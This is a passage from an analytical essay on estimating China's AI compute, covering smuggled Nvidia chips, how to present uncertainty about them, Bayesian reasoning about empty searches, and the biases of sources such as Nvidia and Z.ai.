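Ignoring unseen chips is defensible if the analyst labels the result clearly. Federal Reserve staff, for example, marked China's figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information. But readers can't tell from a lower bound whether the true figure is 10% higher or three times as high, and people who copy the number tend to drop the label.

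Adding the same percentage to two projects' capacity to account for unseen chips can't change which is larger. It widens the gap between Horinger and Ulanqab from 27,000 to 40,000 H100e, although there is no evidence that either site has any smuggled chips. The right percentage also changes quickly. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025 and Huawei then added the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects for 2026, smuggled chips would fall from about 50% of China's other holdings to about 30% of them.

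The worst case is useful for testing whether a ranking holds. China stays behind Microsoft and Google even at the top of the smuggling interval, so those comparisons are fairly safe. But the worst case is a misleading description of what probably exists. It puts Horinger ahead of Colossus 2 only by assuming that every smuggled chip went to Horinger, a campus that couldn't cool them. Making the same assumption for Ulanqab and Wuhu as well would count the same chips three times. King's upper limit of 9 million H100e for rented chips has a similar problem, since Chinese firms could reach it only if nobody else rented any.

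A probability range is the best of the four for most purposes, because it can show that Colossus 2 is safely ahead and that the order of the Chinese sites is uncertain. But small probabilities depend heavily on the shape of the assumed distribution. If the errors on the two sides of Epoch AI's smuggling model are perfectly correlated, the median falls to about 600,000 H100e and the interval widens to 200,000–1.9 million. The chance that all smuggled chips together exceed the August gap barely changes, from 20% to 21%. The chance that half of them exceed it rises from 1.4% to 3.6%, so it is better described as "a few per cent at most" than as "1.4%".

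Reporting how much hidden capacity would reverse the ranking, alongside the range, keeps readers from relying too much on the curve. Even readers who reject the smuggling model can see that Horinger would need about a million hidden H100e to reverse the ranking, and can judge whether its cooling could support that many.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Failing to find hidden chips is evidence against them only if the search would probably have found them. The standard formula is:

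Chance they exist after an empty search = (earlier chance × chance of missing them) ÷ (earlier chance × chance of missing them + earlier chance that they don't exist)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret gigawatt site, and that a satellite search would miss such a site 5% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain company has 2,000 smuggled chips, and that the search would miss them 95% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still 49%. These inputs are invented, but it is realistic that an empty search would reveal much more about a gigawatt site than about a few thousand chips.

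A site's absence from a database is weak evidence unless the database would normally include such a site. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. An older Chinese data centre refilled with smuggled servers could fall outside those limits.

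Purchase records have similar gaps, since the C4ADS search couldn't have found a private company's order. But the trade figures that Juniewicz compared could have provided evidence against smuggling. If China's recorded server imports had matched Malaysia's recorded exports, large undeclared shipments by that route would have seemed less likely. The figures didn't match, so smuggling remains possible but unproven.

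Jensen Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" was weak for the same reason. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips finally went. Huang also argued that nobody could slip a Grace Blackwell system into a backpack because it weighs nearly two tonnes. His point holds for hand luggage, but the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went as freight.

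### Sources with an interest in the answer

Many of the people with the best information would benefit from a high or low figure. Nvidia had a reason to prefer a low figure for smuggling, because evidence of smuggling invites stricter controls and closer inspection of its customers. Grunewald points out that Huang denied any evidence of smuggling for years while lobbying to sell more AI chips to China. If Nvidia would have denied smuggling either way, the denial shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. Huang's admission to senators in December 2026 deserves more weight because it went against that interest. But he gave no number, so his admission supports the view that smuggling happens but doesn't help readers choose between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

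The direction of a bias isn't always obvious. Someone who wants stricter enforcement can cite a high smuggling figure to argue for more inspectors, while an opponent of the controls can cite the same figure to argue that they don't work. Officials who want to show that the controls are succeeding have a reason to prefer a low figure for Huawei's output. Knowing who benefits from a figure is a reason to look for another source, but it isn't enough to justify adjusting the figure up or down.

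Physical limits are a better check, as a claim by the Chinese AI company Z.ai shows. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had started up a 1 GW data centre built entirely with Chinese chips. Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has reasons to announce a large site and to say that the site contains no Nvidia hardware.

At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 1 GW of IT power would provide about 480,000 H100e, more than four times Ulanqab's total. Reaching that would take about 630,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 70% of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Horinger and Ulanqab would account for another 27%, leaving almost none for the rest of China. Huawei sold more chips after March, and Z.ai may use other Chinese suppliers as well, so the claim isn't impossible. But Cottier and Bye didn't include the site among Horinger's likely rivals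 three months later, and their search should have found a gigawatt site. The gigawatt figure is therefore more likely to be the site's planned size or power supply than the power of the chips already running.
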